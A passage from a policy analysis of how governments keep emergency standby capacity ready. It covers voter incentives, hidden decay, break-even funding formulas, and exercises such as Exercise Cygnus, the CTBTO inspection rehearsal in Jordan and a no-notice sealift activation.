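Healy and Malhotra tested whether elections encourage this neglect. They combined county results from the American presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage. Their basic equation was

V = county effect + year effect + b₁(damage) + b₂(relief) + b₃(preparedness) + b₄(previous V)

V is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party. Relief and preparedness are each ln(dollars per person + 1) over the three years before the election. The logarithm keeps a few counties with huge payments from dominating the result. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as their usual exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect removes national swings. The equation therefore shows whether the president's party did better in a county after it received more money than usual.

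Relief spending increased the party's vote share. In a version of the model that also accounted for earlier preparedness spending, b₂ was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimate for preparedness spending was −0.136, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Voters did not reward even preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term, so delayed credit is probably not the main explanation.

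Federal spending was consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Relief for collective needs, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect on votes. This suggests that politicians have little to gain electorally from funding standby capacity such as warehouses and inspectorates, which don't provide direct payments to individuals even in an emergency.

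Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of damage. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 per dollar spent. They reached $15 by adding the benefits in later cycles, assuming 4 percent interest and that what the money bought loses 6 percent of its value a year. Their standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27.

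That figure is a poor measure of the value of standby capacity. Healy and Malhotra found no significant separate effect from spending on emergency response, such as training firefighters. The savings came from other preparedness spending, which includes flood control. Their damage figures also cover only property and crops, so they exclude any lives that better-trained responders saved.

Later researchers have disputed the idea that voters do not want preparedness. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent would put relief first. They also asked people to judge a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending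 more on relief. A second survey in 2023 also found a strong preference for prevention, so the pandemic alone does not explain the result.

People can give survey answers that make them look good, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved 82 percent of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990, compared with 75 percent of such referendums on all subjects. With so few cases, one more defeat would have made the approval rate for preparedness the lower of the two. Some of the votes also followed a recent disaster.

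An experiment in Malawi helps reconcile these results. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in a flood-prone region to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament. Respondents rewarded efforts at relief more than preparedness efforts. But when they learned whether the efforts had worked, they valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. Hartmann concludes that voters doubt that preparedness will work. A formal model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty adds another reason for doubt: voters can't tell whether a politician is spending on prevention to protect them or to profit from the contracts. Hartmann found no evidence that corruption explained the doubts in Malawi.

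More recent work also suggests that voters don't inherently prefer relief. *Prevention or relief?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supported relief no more than prevention. Politicians may not realise this. Legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, according to a 2022 study summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

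Most likely, voters approve of preparedness when they are told about it, but seldom hear who paid for it or who cut it. A politician can then cut a standby capacity without losing votes, even if most voters would have wanted to keep it. Publicity might help. In the late 1990s FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact, which involved local businesses and residents. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in the counties with these grants than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. The Bush administration cancelled the scheme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The scheme had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

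### How decay stays hidden

The responsible agencies often miss the decay, so voters are unlikely to notice it. Agencies usually rate their own readiness and tend to overrate it.

International health rules require countries to report each year on their ability to handle outbreaks. Since 2016, countries have also been able to invite outside experts to take part in a joint evaluation. In *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026) compared 108 pairs of self-assessments and joint evaluations from 93 countries, each pair completed in the same year. The self-assessed scores were on average 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. For emergency response and early-warning surveillance, the gap was more than 20 points, a full grade on the underlying five-level scale.

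The average gap between officials' and outsiders' scores narrowed from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 in 2022–23. Clearer definitions probably helped, but different countries took part in each period, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Scores that agree can also be wrong, because outsiders and officials can make the same mistake if they look at the same paperwork. Earlier studies found no clear link between either set of scores and how countries fared against COVID-19.

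An inventory doesn't show decay unless someone tests the items on it. Nevada's warehouses were full of equipment for nuclear tests, much of it obsolete, and France's reserve of 700 million masks looked adequate until laboratories examined it.

Plans are even easier to count. Defence Online (2026) reports that the British government is revising its "War Books", classified crisis plans that it last updated in 2004. For 22 years officials could truthfully report that the plans existed, and secrecy made it hard for anyone outside government to see how old they were.

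Budgets can also affect what experts report. The directors of the American nuclear laboratories have certified for decades that the country does not need to resume testing. Scheber (2025), in *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure*, argues that this judgement has probably been somewhat biased, because the directors expected to pay for a test out of their other programmes' budgets. Scheber, who wants the government to restore its readiness to test, does not show that any certification was wrong. But the directors did have a conflict of interest, and the same conflict would exist in any agency that had to pay for its own emergency work.

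### What outside checks add

Since COVID-19, Britain has introduced several new checks, including the National Capabilities Assessment, which the government uses to judge whether it could cope with the worst plausible version of each major risk. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes the latest assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated red team challenged the assessment's assumptions as an opponent would. A red team can catch problems that no single department would look for, such as two plans that rely on the same reservists.

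But the assessment is internal. The Cabinet Office says the government is addressing the assessment's "systemic findings" but does not say what they are, so outsiders cannot tell whether the red team changed any rating.

Local assessments in Britain have compared councils' and emergency services' plans with national ones and found mismatches. The government also intends to have independent panels examine its preparations for the most serious risks, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. According to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), the panels are a response to a recommendation from the COVID-19 inquiry.

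A UK parliamentary committee has complained that it is unclear which departments are responsible for which parts of national security, and warned that the Cabinet Office's oversight may be too weak. A government needs both red teams and parliamentary committees, because a red team with access to secret plans can find more than a committee can, but a committee that publishes its findings puts more pressure on ministers to act.

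Organisations outside government can also preserve lessons that officials forget. Stark argues that professional associations, research centres and advocacy groups often keep those lessons longer because they face less political pressure to keep reorganising.

Even when a review finds decay, funding for repairs may not follow. Auditors reported in 2009 that Nevada's readiness had deteriorated, but the programme still lost its separate budget in fiscal year 2010. Such reviews also do not put the capacity into operation, which requires an exercise or a no-notice test.

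### When letting a capacity lapse is right

Some standby capacity should lapse, because keeping it costs more than it is worth. Let C be the yearly cost of upkeep, p the chance of needing the capacity in a given year, and L the loss that readiness would avert. L is the difference between the harm with a ready capacity and the harm if the government had to improvise or rebuild. The average benefit each year is p × L, so upkeep is worth paying for when pL is greater than C. The break-even point is

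L = C / p

A capacity that costs $80 million a year and has a 2 percent chance of being used each year must avert a loss of at least $4 billion to justify its cost. At 2 percent a year, the average wait before it is used is 50 years, and upkeep over that time costs $4 billion.

| Yearly chance of need | Average wait | Loss that $80 million a year must avert |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | $800 million |
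| 5% | 20 years | $1.6 billion |
| 2% | 50 years | $4 billion |
| 1% | 100 years | $8 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | $80 billion |

L is small when the government could buy what it needs on the open market, when it would have enough warning to rebuild, or when the capacity is obsolete. NNSA makes the last argument when it says it would rather rebuild nuclear test facilities if they are needed than maintain obsolete ones. Scheber objects that NNSA assumes a president would order a test only in a national emergency, when a 36-month wait would make little sense. To settle the disagreement, they need to estimate L, which here is how much worse off the country would be for having waited.

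The simple formula treats readiness as all or nothing, so a government choosing between levels of readiness should instead compare the extra cost of each step with the extra loss it would avert. By the 1997 estimates, the American draft boards cost $5.6 million a year and would save 157 days in a draft. If the chance of a draft was 1 percent a year, saving those days would have to avert $560 million in losses to justify the boards' cost, or about $3.6 million a day. Registration would have to avert about $24 million for each day it saved.

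The formula also ignores the chance that the capacity fails when called on. If it works with probability r, the break-even loss becomes C / (p × r). At r = 0.5, the break-even loss in the example doubles from $4 billion to $8 billion. Hidden decay lowers r while the budget stays the same, so a capacity may stop being worth its cost without its owner knowing.

The probability of need is usually uncertain too. If experts are evenly split between 0.2 percent and 3.8 percent a year, the right figure to use is their average, 2 percent, which gives the same $4 billion break-even as before. Averaging the break-evens for the two estimates would instead give about $21 billion, which is far too high because it gives too much weight to the experts who think the emergency is unlikely.

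Sometimes there is no credible average. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out risks that it rates below 1 in 100,000 a year. At that probability, an $80 million capacity would have to avert an $8 trillion loss to break even, so a small error in the estimate could reverse the decision. For AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues suggest rules that need no probabilities, such as keeping capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or those that have no substitute. In their small pilot, most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking of capabilities, though nobody rated any capability more than twice. Such rules can help a government decide which capabilities to keep first, but not how much to spend in total.

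Two other omissions make readiness look less valuable than it is. A capacity that others know about may deter the behaviour it is meant to deal with. A government may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as households do when they insure their homes.

### Ways to protect the money

A government that wants to keep a capacity has to fund it even in years when it isn't needed. A separate budget line makes any shortfall visible, as the one for nuclear test readiness did while it lasted, but it is also easy to find and cut. The risk with larger earmarks is that governments can fill them with things they were already doing. NATO members have agreed to spend 1.5 percent of GDP on resilience and indirect defence. The Record's *U.K. security ministers at parliamentary hearing* reports that British parliamentarians worried this could mean repackaging existing activity.

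Multi-year funding protects a programme from the annual budget round until the money runs out and the programme has to compete for funds again. In 2006 California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including $3 billion for levees in the Central Valley. State officials had published warnings about the flood danger in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina. Borrowing suits levees, which last for decades, better than it suits a standby agency's salaries, which are due every year.

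Some funds hold money for the emergency itself and release it when they are activated. A presidential declaration, for example, opens the US Disaster Relief Fund to the affected area. Healy and Malhotra cite evidence that politics influences these declarations and drove nearly half of FEMA's relief payments. Scheber proposes a similar fund for nuclear testing, which would also remove the laboratory directors' conflict of interest. A test cost about $100 million in 1992, when the equipment and crews were ready, and would presumably cost more now.

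Such a fund saves little time if the people and equipment are gone. In the earlier example of a mothballed chemical inspectorate, immediate funding would cut the time needed to get ready only from 85 days to 75, because repairs and training would take as long as before. The fund is therefore best for things a government can buy quickly, and a poor substitute for paying specialists between emergencies.

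Preparedness funded by fees on the regulated industry does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for tax revenue. American nuclear power plants, for example, pay for the federal programme that tests emergency plans in the surrounding area. But companies that pay for a capacity have a reason to lobby for a smaller one, and the income falls if the industry shrinks. If an agency's emergency task is to halt the industry's work, it could lose its income when it does so, and it would need a reserve large enough to keep operating while the restrictions lasted.

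## What exercises and drills preserve, and what they cost

An exercise puts a standby capacity to use without waiting for an emergency. The cheapest kind is usually a tabletop exercise, in which officials only talk through their response. In a single-task drill, people perform one step of the job, such as phoning everyone on a duty list or taking a reading with an instrument. In a full-scale exercise, people use their equipment to do the real task under simulated conditions. The most realistic kind is a no-notice test, in which people are ordered to activate a capacity without warning.

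Many governments also run functional exercises, which are more realistic than tabletop exercises but less realistic than full-scale ones. Officials work from their own emergency centres and send each other real messages, but nobody goes into the field.

| Exercise | Decay it can reveal | What it can restore | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Outdated plans, missing legal powers, confusion over who is in charge | Knowledge of roles and contacts | Broken equipment, lost practical skills |
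| Single-task drill | Loss of one skill, faults in one kind of equipment | That skill | Poor coordination between teams |
| Full-scale | Weak teamwork, faulty equipment, transport problems | Individual and team skills | Slow mobilisation, because everyone knows the date |
| No-notice | Long readiness times, missing staff, inflated readiness reports | Practice at starting up | Whether the capacity could keep going for months |

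An exercise directly restores only the skills a capacity depends on, because people practice a task by doing it. An exercise may reveal that masks have expired or that a statute has lapsed, but someone then has to buy new masks or pass a new law.

Skills fade within months, but full-scale exercises are so expensive that an agency may hold one only once every several years. It can get most of the benefit of drills and full-scale exercises by drilling individuals often and testing the whole system occasionally.

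### What the research shows

Researchers mostly approve of exercises, but their evidence is weak. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and calls exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response. It also recommends more rigorous evaluation and more standardized methods.

A more recent review of public health exercises, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, assessed 15 studies against a quality checklist. Only six reported enough to meet more than half of the items, and only two met all of them. Many did not clearly explain their research question or how they collected and analysed their data. Most of the studies covered tabletop exercises, so they offer little guidance on the more expensive kinds. In four studies, participants also had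 training beforehand, which makes it hard to tell whether they learned from the exercise or the training.

*Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* describes a typical design. Researchers tested participants' knowledge before and after training, used a checklist to observe them during an exercise, and then interviewed them. This design can show that people know more at the end of the day than at the start, but not how much they will remember a year later or whether their agency will respond faster.

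A better study would compare how agencies that had exercised and similar agencies that had not performed in the same real emergency. Such emergencies are rare, and the agencies that exercise most often probably also differ from the others in funding and leadership. So far, the research supports only the claim that exercises teach participants something and reveal faults. Individual cases are a better guide to what happens to those faults afterwards.

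### Rehearsing a nuclear inspection in Jordan

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions and let international inspectors search a country for evidence of one. It is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Until it is, no government can request an inspection. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has therefore spent decades preparing inspectors who have never been allowed to carry out a real inspection under the treaty. It keeps a roster of trained people to call on, as the UN did for Iraq.

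In November 2014 the CTBTO held a five-week exercise beside the Dead Sea. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) is a technical observer's account of it. In the scenario, monitoring stations had picked up a tremor and traces of radioactive xenon from an imaginary country called Maridia. Experts from seven countries designed the evidence. They set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them. Only a small control team knew the scenario in advance.

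Forty inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows. They marked 29 places of interest from the air and on the ground, and soon focused on two. At an old quarry they drilled into the soil and found xenon and argon at levels that one expert considered strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. They used 15 of the treaty's 17 inspection techniques, up from 10 at the previous exercise, in Kazakhstan in 2008.

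The inspectors also got practice dealing with an uncooperative host. The people playing Maridia's officials blamed the tremor on an earthquake and the xenon on a factory that made medical isotopes. They delayed the drilling equipment for several days. When a cap came off a pipe in one inspector's hand, they threatened to bar the inspector from the site. Inspectors would find it hard to learn from a manual how to handle such disputes.

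The exercise also exposed physical decay. A high-resolution camera and some radiation detectors malfunctioned, and experts told Mackby that the CTBTO should probably have run or tested its equipment more often while it sat in the Vienna warehouse. Some inspectors missed obvious clues, and the team took too few samples.

John Walker, who led the evaluation, told Inter Press Service that the exercise had met its own goals and improved on the one in 2008. Practice was probably not the only reason for the improvement. The United States, which has more experience of nuclear testing than any other country, sent experts to Jordan after staying away in 2008.

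The exercise was a poor test of how quickly the CTBTO could mobilise. Inspectors have six days to arrive once the treaty's governing council approves an inspection, and the CTBTO packed and sent 150 tonnes of equipment within that limit. But it had spent four years preparing, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014), and everyone knew when the order would come. A surprise order to assemble the team and load the containers would test mobilisation better and cost much less than five weeks in the field.

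Published costs for the exercise differ by a factor of two. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* put the total at $10.3 million, including government-contributed goods and services. But the CTBTO valued those contributions alone at $10 million, and Mackby reports that its secretariat spent another $10 million, so the full cost was probably about $20 million.

The CTBTO did not hold another exercise on this scale for twelve years. CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* announced the original plan, but the exercise began in Namibia in October 2026 instead. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it involved about 250 experts and another 150 tonnes of equipment. If 10 percent of the remaining people who had worked in Jordan left the field each year, 28 percent (0.9^12) of the original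 group would still have been available for Namibia. Smaller exercises and courses can pass on some of what the people who left knew, but they cannot reproduce the experience of running a whole inspection.

A $20 million exercise held every twelve years costs about $1.7 million a year, or about 1.2 percent of the CTBTO's 2025 budget of $139.3 million (CTBTO, 2025). Holding one every four years would take up 3.6 percent.

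### Ordering cargo ships to sea without warning

The United States keeps a reserve of cargo ships in port, with small crews, to carry the army's vehicles and supplies to a distant war. In 2019 there were 61 of them, with an average age of 44 years.

On 16 September 2019, US Transportation Command ordered 28 of the ships to get ready for sea within five days. It added five more ships later that week. The command usually runs four such tests a year but had never tried one this large, according to The War Zone's *Pentagon Orders Sudden Deployment Drill Of Unprecedented Size For Its Sealift Ships*. *Turbo Activation* (Mercogliano, 2019) summarises the command's report on the results.

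| Stage | What the command measured | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 39 of 61 ships fit to receive the order | 63.9% |
| Ready for sea on time | 27 of the 33 ships ordered to sail | 81.8% |
| Reliable at sea | Engines, steering, crew training and other operations | 77.8% |
| All three | The three rates multiplied together | 40.7% |

Moderate weaknesses at each stage combined into a large one, as with the fourteen areas of a nuclear test. Commanders could count on about 4.3 million of the fleet's 10.5 million square feet of cargo space, or about 41 percent. To reach their goal of 85 percent, the fleet would have needed a success rate of about 95 percent at each stage.

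Bad luck explains little of the shortfall. A tropical storm delayed two of the six late ships, and a third could not fit under a bridge. If those three had left on time, the overall rate would have risen only to 45 percent. Most of the shortfall came from the 22 ships already out of action when the order arrived. Six months earlier, officials had shown Congress a chart listing only 13 ships as out of action. The fleet may have deteriorated over the summer, or people may have reported its condition more honestly because the ships might have to sail.

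Some faults became apparent only at sea. None of the four large vehicle carriers, the newest ships in the fleet and its main cargo movers, completed a run at full operating speed. Their design speed was 24 knots, but turbocharger damage limited one to 18 knots, and an overheating engine limited another to 16.4. An inspector in port could easily have missed both problems.

The test was less informative about crews. The ships had 333 mariners aboard at the start and needed 683 more. The operators found them without much trouble, except where the storm interfered. But the unions had advertised the jobs as ten-day voyages, which mariners could take between their regular postings. In a war the government would need crews for all the ships at once, perhaps for many months. Mercogliano points out that the pool of qualified people is shrinking, because the number of large American-flagged merchant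 ships fell from nearly 400 in 1990 to 185 in 2019.

The test measured the fleet's decay well, but the government repaired little of it. The Navy had already told Congress in 2018 it would extend the lives of 31 ships, buy an estimated 26 used ones and build others. By February 2025, it and its partner agencies had extended the lives of six, bought seven and started building none, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025). Life extensions had become more expensive and often did not make the old ships more reliable. Congress had limited purchases of foreign-built ships to ten, and the Navy had dropped its new design because of the cost. The Navy also rejected the inspector general's recommendation to review its strategy every year.

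More time at sea would help with some of these problems, because voyages give crews practice and expose faults early, but it would not solve those that come from a ship being 44 years old. *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* (Martin and Yardley, 2019), a study for the Navy, recommended longer and more frequent voyages and more stable crews.

### Graded exercises around nuclear power plants

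After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required nuclear power plants to have tested emergency plans in order to operate. Every two years, each plant rehearses a serious accident with the state and local governments around it. Officials open their emergency centres, decide whether people within about ten miles should evacuate or stay indoors, and demonstrate tasks such as checking people for contamination. The public does not have to evacuate during the exercise. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the state and local governments, and the NRC evaluates the plant.

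If an exercise reveals a fault serious enough to cast doubt on whether officials could protect the public, FEMA expects them to correct it within 120 days, usually by repeating that part of the exercise. They can leave a lesser fault until the next exercise, two years later. If the NRC finds that emergency preparedness around a plant is inadequate and nobody corrects the problem within four months, the NRC has to decide whether to shut the reactor down.

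Between the big exercises, the NRC also tracks how often plant staff classify an emergency correctly, notify the authorities on time and recommend the right protective action. To stay in the top band, a plant must get at least 90 percent of these right over two years, and at least 80 percent of its key emergency staff must have taken part in a drill or similar practice during that time. Participation is counted by named individual, so a plant cannot meet the requirement by sending the same few experts to every exercise.

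Plant owners pay FEMA's costs through fees. The programme cost roughly $34 million a year in the early 2020s and covered about 55 sites, which is around $620,000 per site a year, or $1.2 million for each two-year cycle. That money pays for plan reviews and other assistance as well as grading exercises. It does not include the plants' own spending, or most of the time that police officers, nurses and county officials contribute.

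These exercises are hard to judge by results because no American plant has had an accident requiring a large evacuation since 1979. High grades show only that people can do what the graders look for. James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, reviewed the emergency plans around the Indian Point plant for New York State in 2003 and complained that the plans were designed more to comply with regulations than to protect people from radiation.

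Even so, the programme follows up on exercises better than most. It assigns each fault to someone, sets a deadline, and gives the plant's owner a strong financial reason to help a poor county fix its radios. The pandemic exercises that Britain and the United States held before COVID-19 had no comparable arrangement.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, local emergency groups and other bodies spent three days in Exercise Cygnus, responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when demand on hospitals was close to its peak. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Its report listed 22 lessons. One concern was that hospitals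 planned to free beds by discharging patients into a social care system that might be unable to look after them.

After more than three years, the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 by June 2020, according to evidence the COVID-19 inquiry heard. Officials knew the faults, but many of the people who should have been fixing them had been doing other work. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

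One repair made after Cygnus did help. Officials drafted an emergency law for an influenza pandemic, then adapted it in early 2020, and Parliament passed it as the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction. A draft law costs little to prepare and needs only a small team of lawyers and officials, whereas expanding social care would have taken much more money and the agreement of many more organisations.

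Crimson Contagion, a 2019 American exercise, exposed similar problems but is a weaker test of whether governments learn. HHS ran it as a series of events ending with a four-day functional exercise in August, involving 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, an influenza virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge, states did not know how to ask for supplies, and American factories could not make enough protective equipment.

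The first American case of COVID-19 appeared five months later. Officials might have settled the arguments over leadership in that time, but they could not have built factories or refilled the mask stockpile. They also hadn't needed an exercise to learn that masks could run short, because that had already happened in 2009.

A small budget shortfall can disrupt the follow-up to an exercise. In July 2004, FEMA gathered about 300 officials in Louisiana to plan for a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans. It paid a contractor about $800,000 to prepare and run the exercise. Senate investigators later heard that FEMA had cancelled a follow-up meeting because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Parts of the plan were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005.

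Exercises preserve some skills and reveal faults, but capacity improves only if someone has the money and the duty to fix those faults. These cases do not support the claim that exercises alone prevent atrophy.

A simple model shows how much the repairs matter. Suppose a capacity develops d new faults a year and its owner holds an exercise every T years. Each exercise reveals a share q of the existing faults, and the owner repairs a share f of those before the next one. The number of faults eventually settles at the level where repairs keep pace with new faults. Just before each exercise, that number is

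N = dT / (qf)

In an invented example, a system develops four new faults a year and is exercised every three years, and each exercise reveals 80 percent of the faults present. If the owner repairs 90 percent of the faults found, the number present just before each exercise, N, settles at about 17. If the owner repairs only 8 out of 22, as the British government did after Exercise Cygnus, N settles at about 41.

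In this model, doubling the share of faults repaired does as much good as holding exercises twice as often. In practice it would probably do more, because the same small team often has to run the exercises and make the repairs. If the team spends all its time preparing the next exercise, it repairs a smaller share of the faults.

### Scripts and wrong scenarios

An exercise can also miss important faults. Organisers need a script, or hundreds of people will arrive with nothing to do. But if the script rules out failure, the exercise can only confirm that the plan works.

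The best-known example is Millennium Challenge, a $250 million American military exercise in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the imaginary enemy, sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers put the ships back into play and restricted what the enemy could do. In its own report, the military later admitted restricting the enemy "to the point where the end state was scripted".

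People who take part in similar exercises year after year learn what comes next, and may order an evacuation because the scenario always ends with one. Because of this problem, the NRC began requiring nuclear plants to vary their scenarios in 2011. Each eight-year cycle of exercises must now include an attack on the plant, an accident that gets worse very quickly, and one in which little or no radiation escapes, so that ordering an evacuation could be a mistake.

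Rehearsing the wrong emergency is harder to avoid, because nobody knows which emergency will come next. Cygnus started when influenza had already spread across the country, so participants never had to decide whether to close borders, trace contacts or try to stop the outbreak. Those were the first decisions ministers faced in 2020, and fully acting on all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have filled that gap in preparation.

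In February 2016 Public Health England also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, a one-day tabletop on MERS, which had caused a large outbreak in South Korea the year before. The participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and supplies of protective equipment. But Alice was much smaller than Cygnus, and the government's main pandemic plan was still for influenza. More varied scenarios therefore help only if planners are willing to change the plan afterwards.

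### Britain's 2025 pandemic exercise

The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) quotes the inquiry's recommendation for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to multiple waves over several years. The inquiry also wanted governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six months.

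Exercise Pegasus was Britain's first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus nine years earlier. Thousands of people took part on three days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. According to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the imaginary disease was a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three days dealt in turn with its emergence, attempts to contain it, and limiting the harm once it had spread.

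This design corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus. The disease was not influenza, and participants had to make decisions while it might still be stopped. The gaps of about three weeks between sessions also gave them time to notice problems and look for solutions, which a single three-day event would not have done. But participants knew all the dates, and three days cannot reproduce the exhaustion of a two-year pandemic.

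The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced an influenza strategy from 2011, already draws on early results from Pegasus. According to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, around £1 billion of investment in health protection supports the new strategy. That is a better start than Cygnus had, although the investment covers much more than fixing the faults Pegasus revealed.

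Publication has been slower. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the full report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That would be more than a year after the three main days. Waiting for the last phase makes the report more complete, but outsiders must wait longer to compare the faults with the repairs. The public did not see the Cygnus report until 2020, when a newspaper obtained it before the government released it.

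### What exercises cost

An exercise requires direct spending on transport, contractors, equipment and accommodation, and it takes participants away from their normal jobs. Organisers seldom report the cost of that time, because the participants' employers pay their salaries as usual. An inspector in Jordan told Mackby that nobody was being paid extra.

The table gives prices for the year of each exercise, without adjusting for inflation. The person-day estimates multiply the number of people by the length of the exercise, so they are too high if some people attended only part of it. They also leave out preparation time.

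| Exercise | Type | Direct spending | Participants' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, US, 2004 | Tabletop and planning workshop | About $800,000 | About 300 people for at least five days: 1,500 person-days |
| Drills for individual tasks | Single-task drill | No published figure | No published figure |
| Cygnus, UK, 2016 | Tabletop and functional | No published figure | 950 people for three days: 2,850 person-days |
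| Crimson Contagion, US, 2019 | Functional | No published figure | No published total |
| Pegasus, UK, 2025 | National exercise over three days | No published figure | Thousands of people for up to three days each |
| US nuclear plants, early 2020s | Graded, partly full-scale | About $1.2 million in federal costs per site for each two-year cycle | No published total |
| CTBTO in Jordan, 2014 | Full-scale | About $20 million, including contributions in kind | 200 people for five weeks: 7,000 person-days |
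| CTBTO in Namibia, 2026 | Full-scale | N$150 million, roughly $8–9.5 million | 250 people for six weeks: 10,500 person-days |
| US cargo ships, 2019 | No-notice | No published figure | 683 extra mariners for ten days: 6,830 person-days |

The Namibian figure comes from Hartman (2026), *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, and the conversion assumes 16 to 18 Namibian dollars to the US dollar. The figure may leave out in-kind contributions, which made up half the cost in Jordan, so it is not good evidence that such exercises have become cheaper.

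Staff time probably costs more than direct spending when an exercise is held in offices. Assuming an official's time costs £400 a day, Cygnus used about £1.1 million of staff time. At an assumed $500 a day, participants' time in the Jordan exercise would have been worth $3.5 million, about a sixth of the direct spending.

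## Keeping capacity in shape through routine use

Exercises take people away from their ordinary jobs. A government can also keep standby capacity in shape by giving it routine work that needs the same people, supplies and equipment as an emergency would. Hospitals then use masks before they expire, inspectors stay in practice, and faulty instruments fail on a normal working day, when there is time to fix them. Subcritical experiments give American nuclear testers some of this routine work.

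Ordinary work also pays many of the bills. The yearly cost of readiness is then only the part that the work does not cover:

I = C − B

C is the yearly cost of an organisation that does the ordinary work and is also ready for the emergency. B is the least the government could have paid for the ordinary work alone. The incremental cost of readiness, I, is C minus B.

Suppose an inspectorate spends $200,000 a year on each inspector, including equipment. It needs 80 inspectors for routine inspections, which cost $16 million. To be ready for an emergency, it employs another 20 for $4 million and spends $1.5 million on special training. Readiness therefore adds $5.5 million a year, bringing the total budget to $21.5 million. If the chance of an emergency is 2 percent a year, readiness has to avert a loss of $275 million in that emergency to break even. A separate agency with the same total budget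 but no routine work would have to avert almost $1.1 billion.

Routine use saves money only if somebody needs the ordinary work. If half of those routine inspections were useful only as practice, B would fall to $8 million and readiness would cost $13.5 million.

### Reserves that pass through normal users

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency looks after reserves of fuel, food and medical products. Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* reports that they include nine months' worth of grain and five months' worth of oil products. Private companies own most of the warehouses. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances*, all the stocks are part of normal supply chains and fit for commercial sale. A warehouse can therefore sell ageing grain to a mill and replace it with grain from the new harvest.

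Rotation works only if normal users get through the reserve fast enough. If a reserve holds S units and normal users take U units a year from it, each unit waits about S / U years. Nothing expires as long as

S / U < L

where L is the shelf life in years. If all of Finland's grain passed through the reserve, each tonne would wait nine months. If only a fifth of it did, each tonne would wait almost four years.

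Rotation could have saved many of the masks that expired in American warehouses. With a full reserve of 100 million, the government would have had to route 20 million masks a year through its stockpile, a little over 1 percent of American production, and find customers for them. It would still have paid for the first purchase, storage and handling, but not for a new set of masks every five years. Rotation can't save anthrax vaccine in the same way, because so few people use it in ordinary times.

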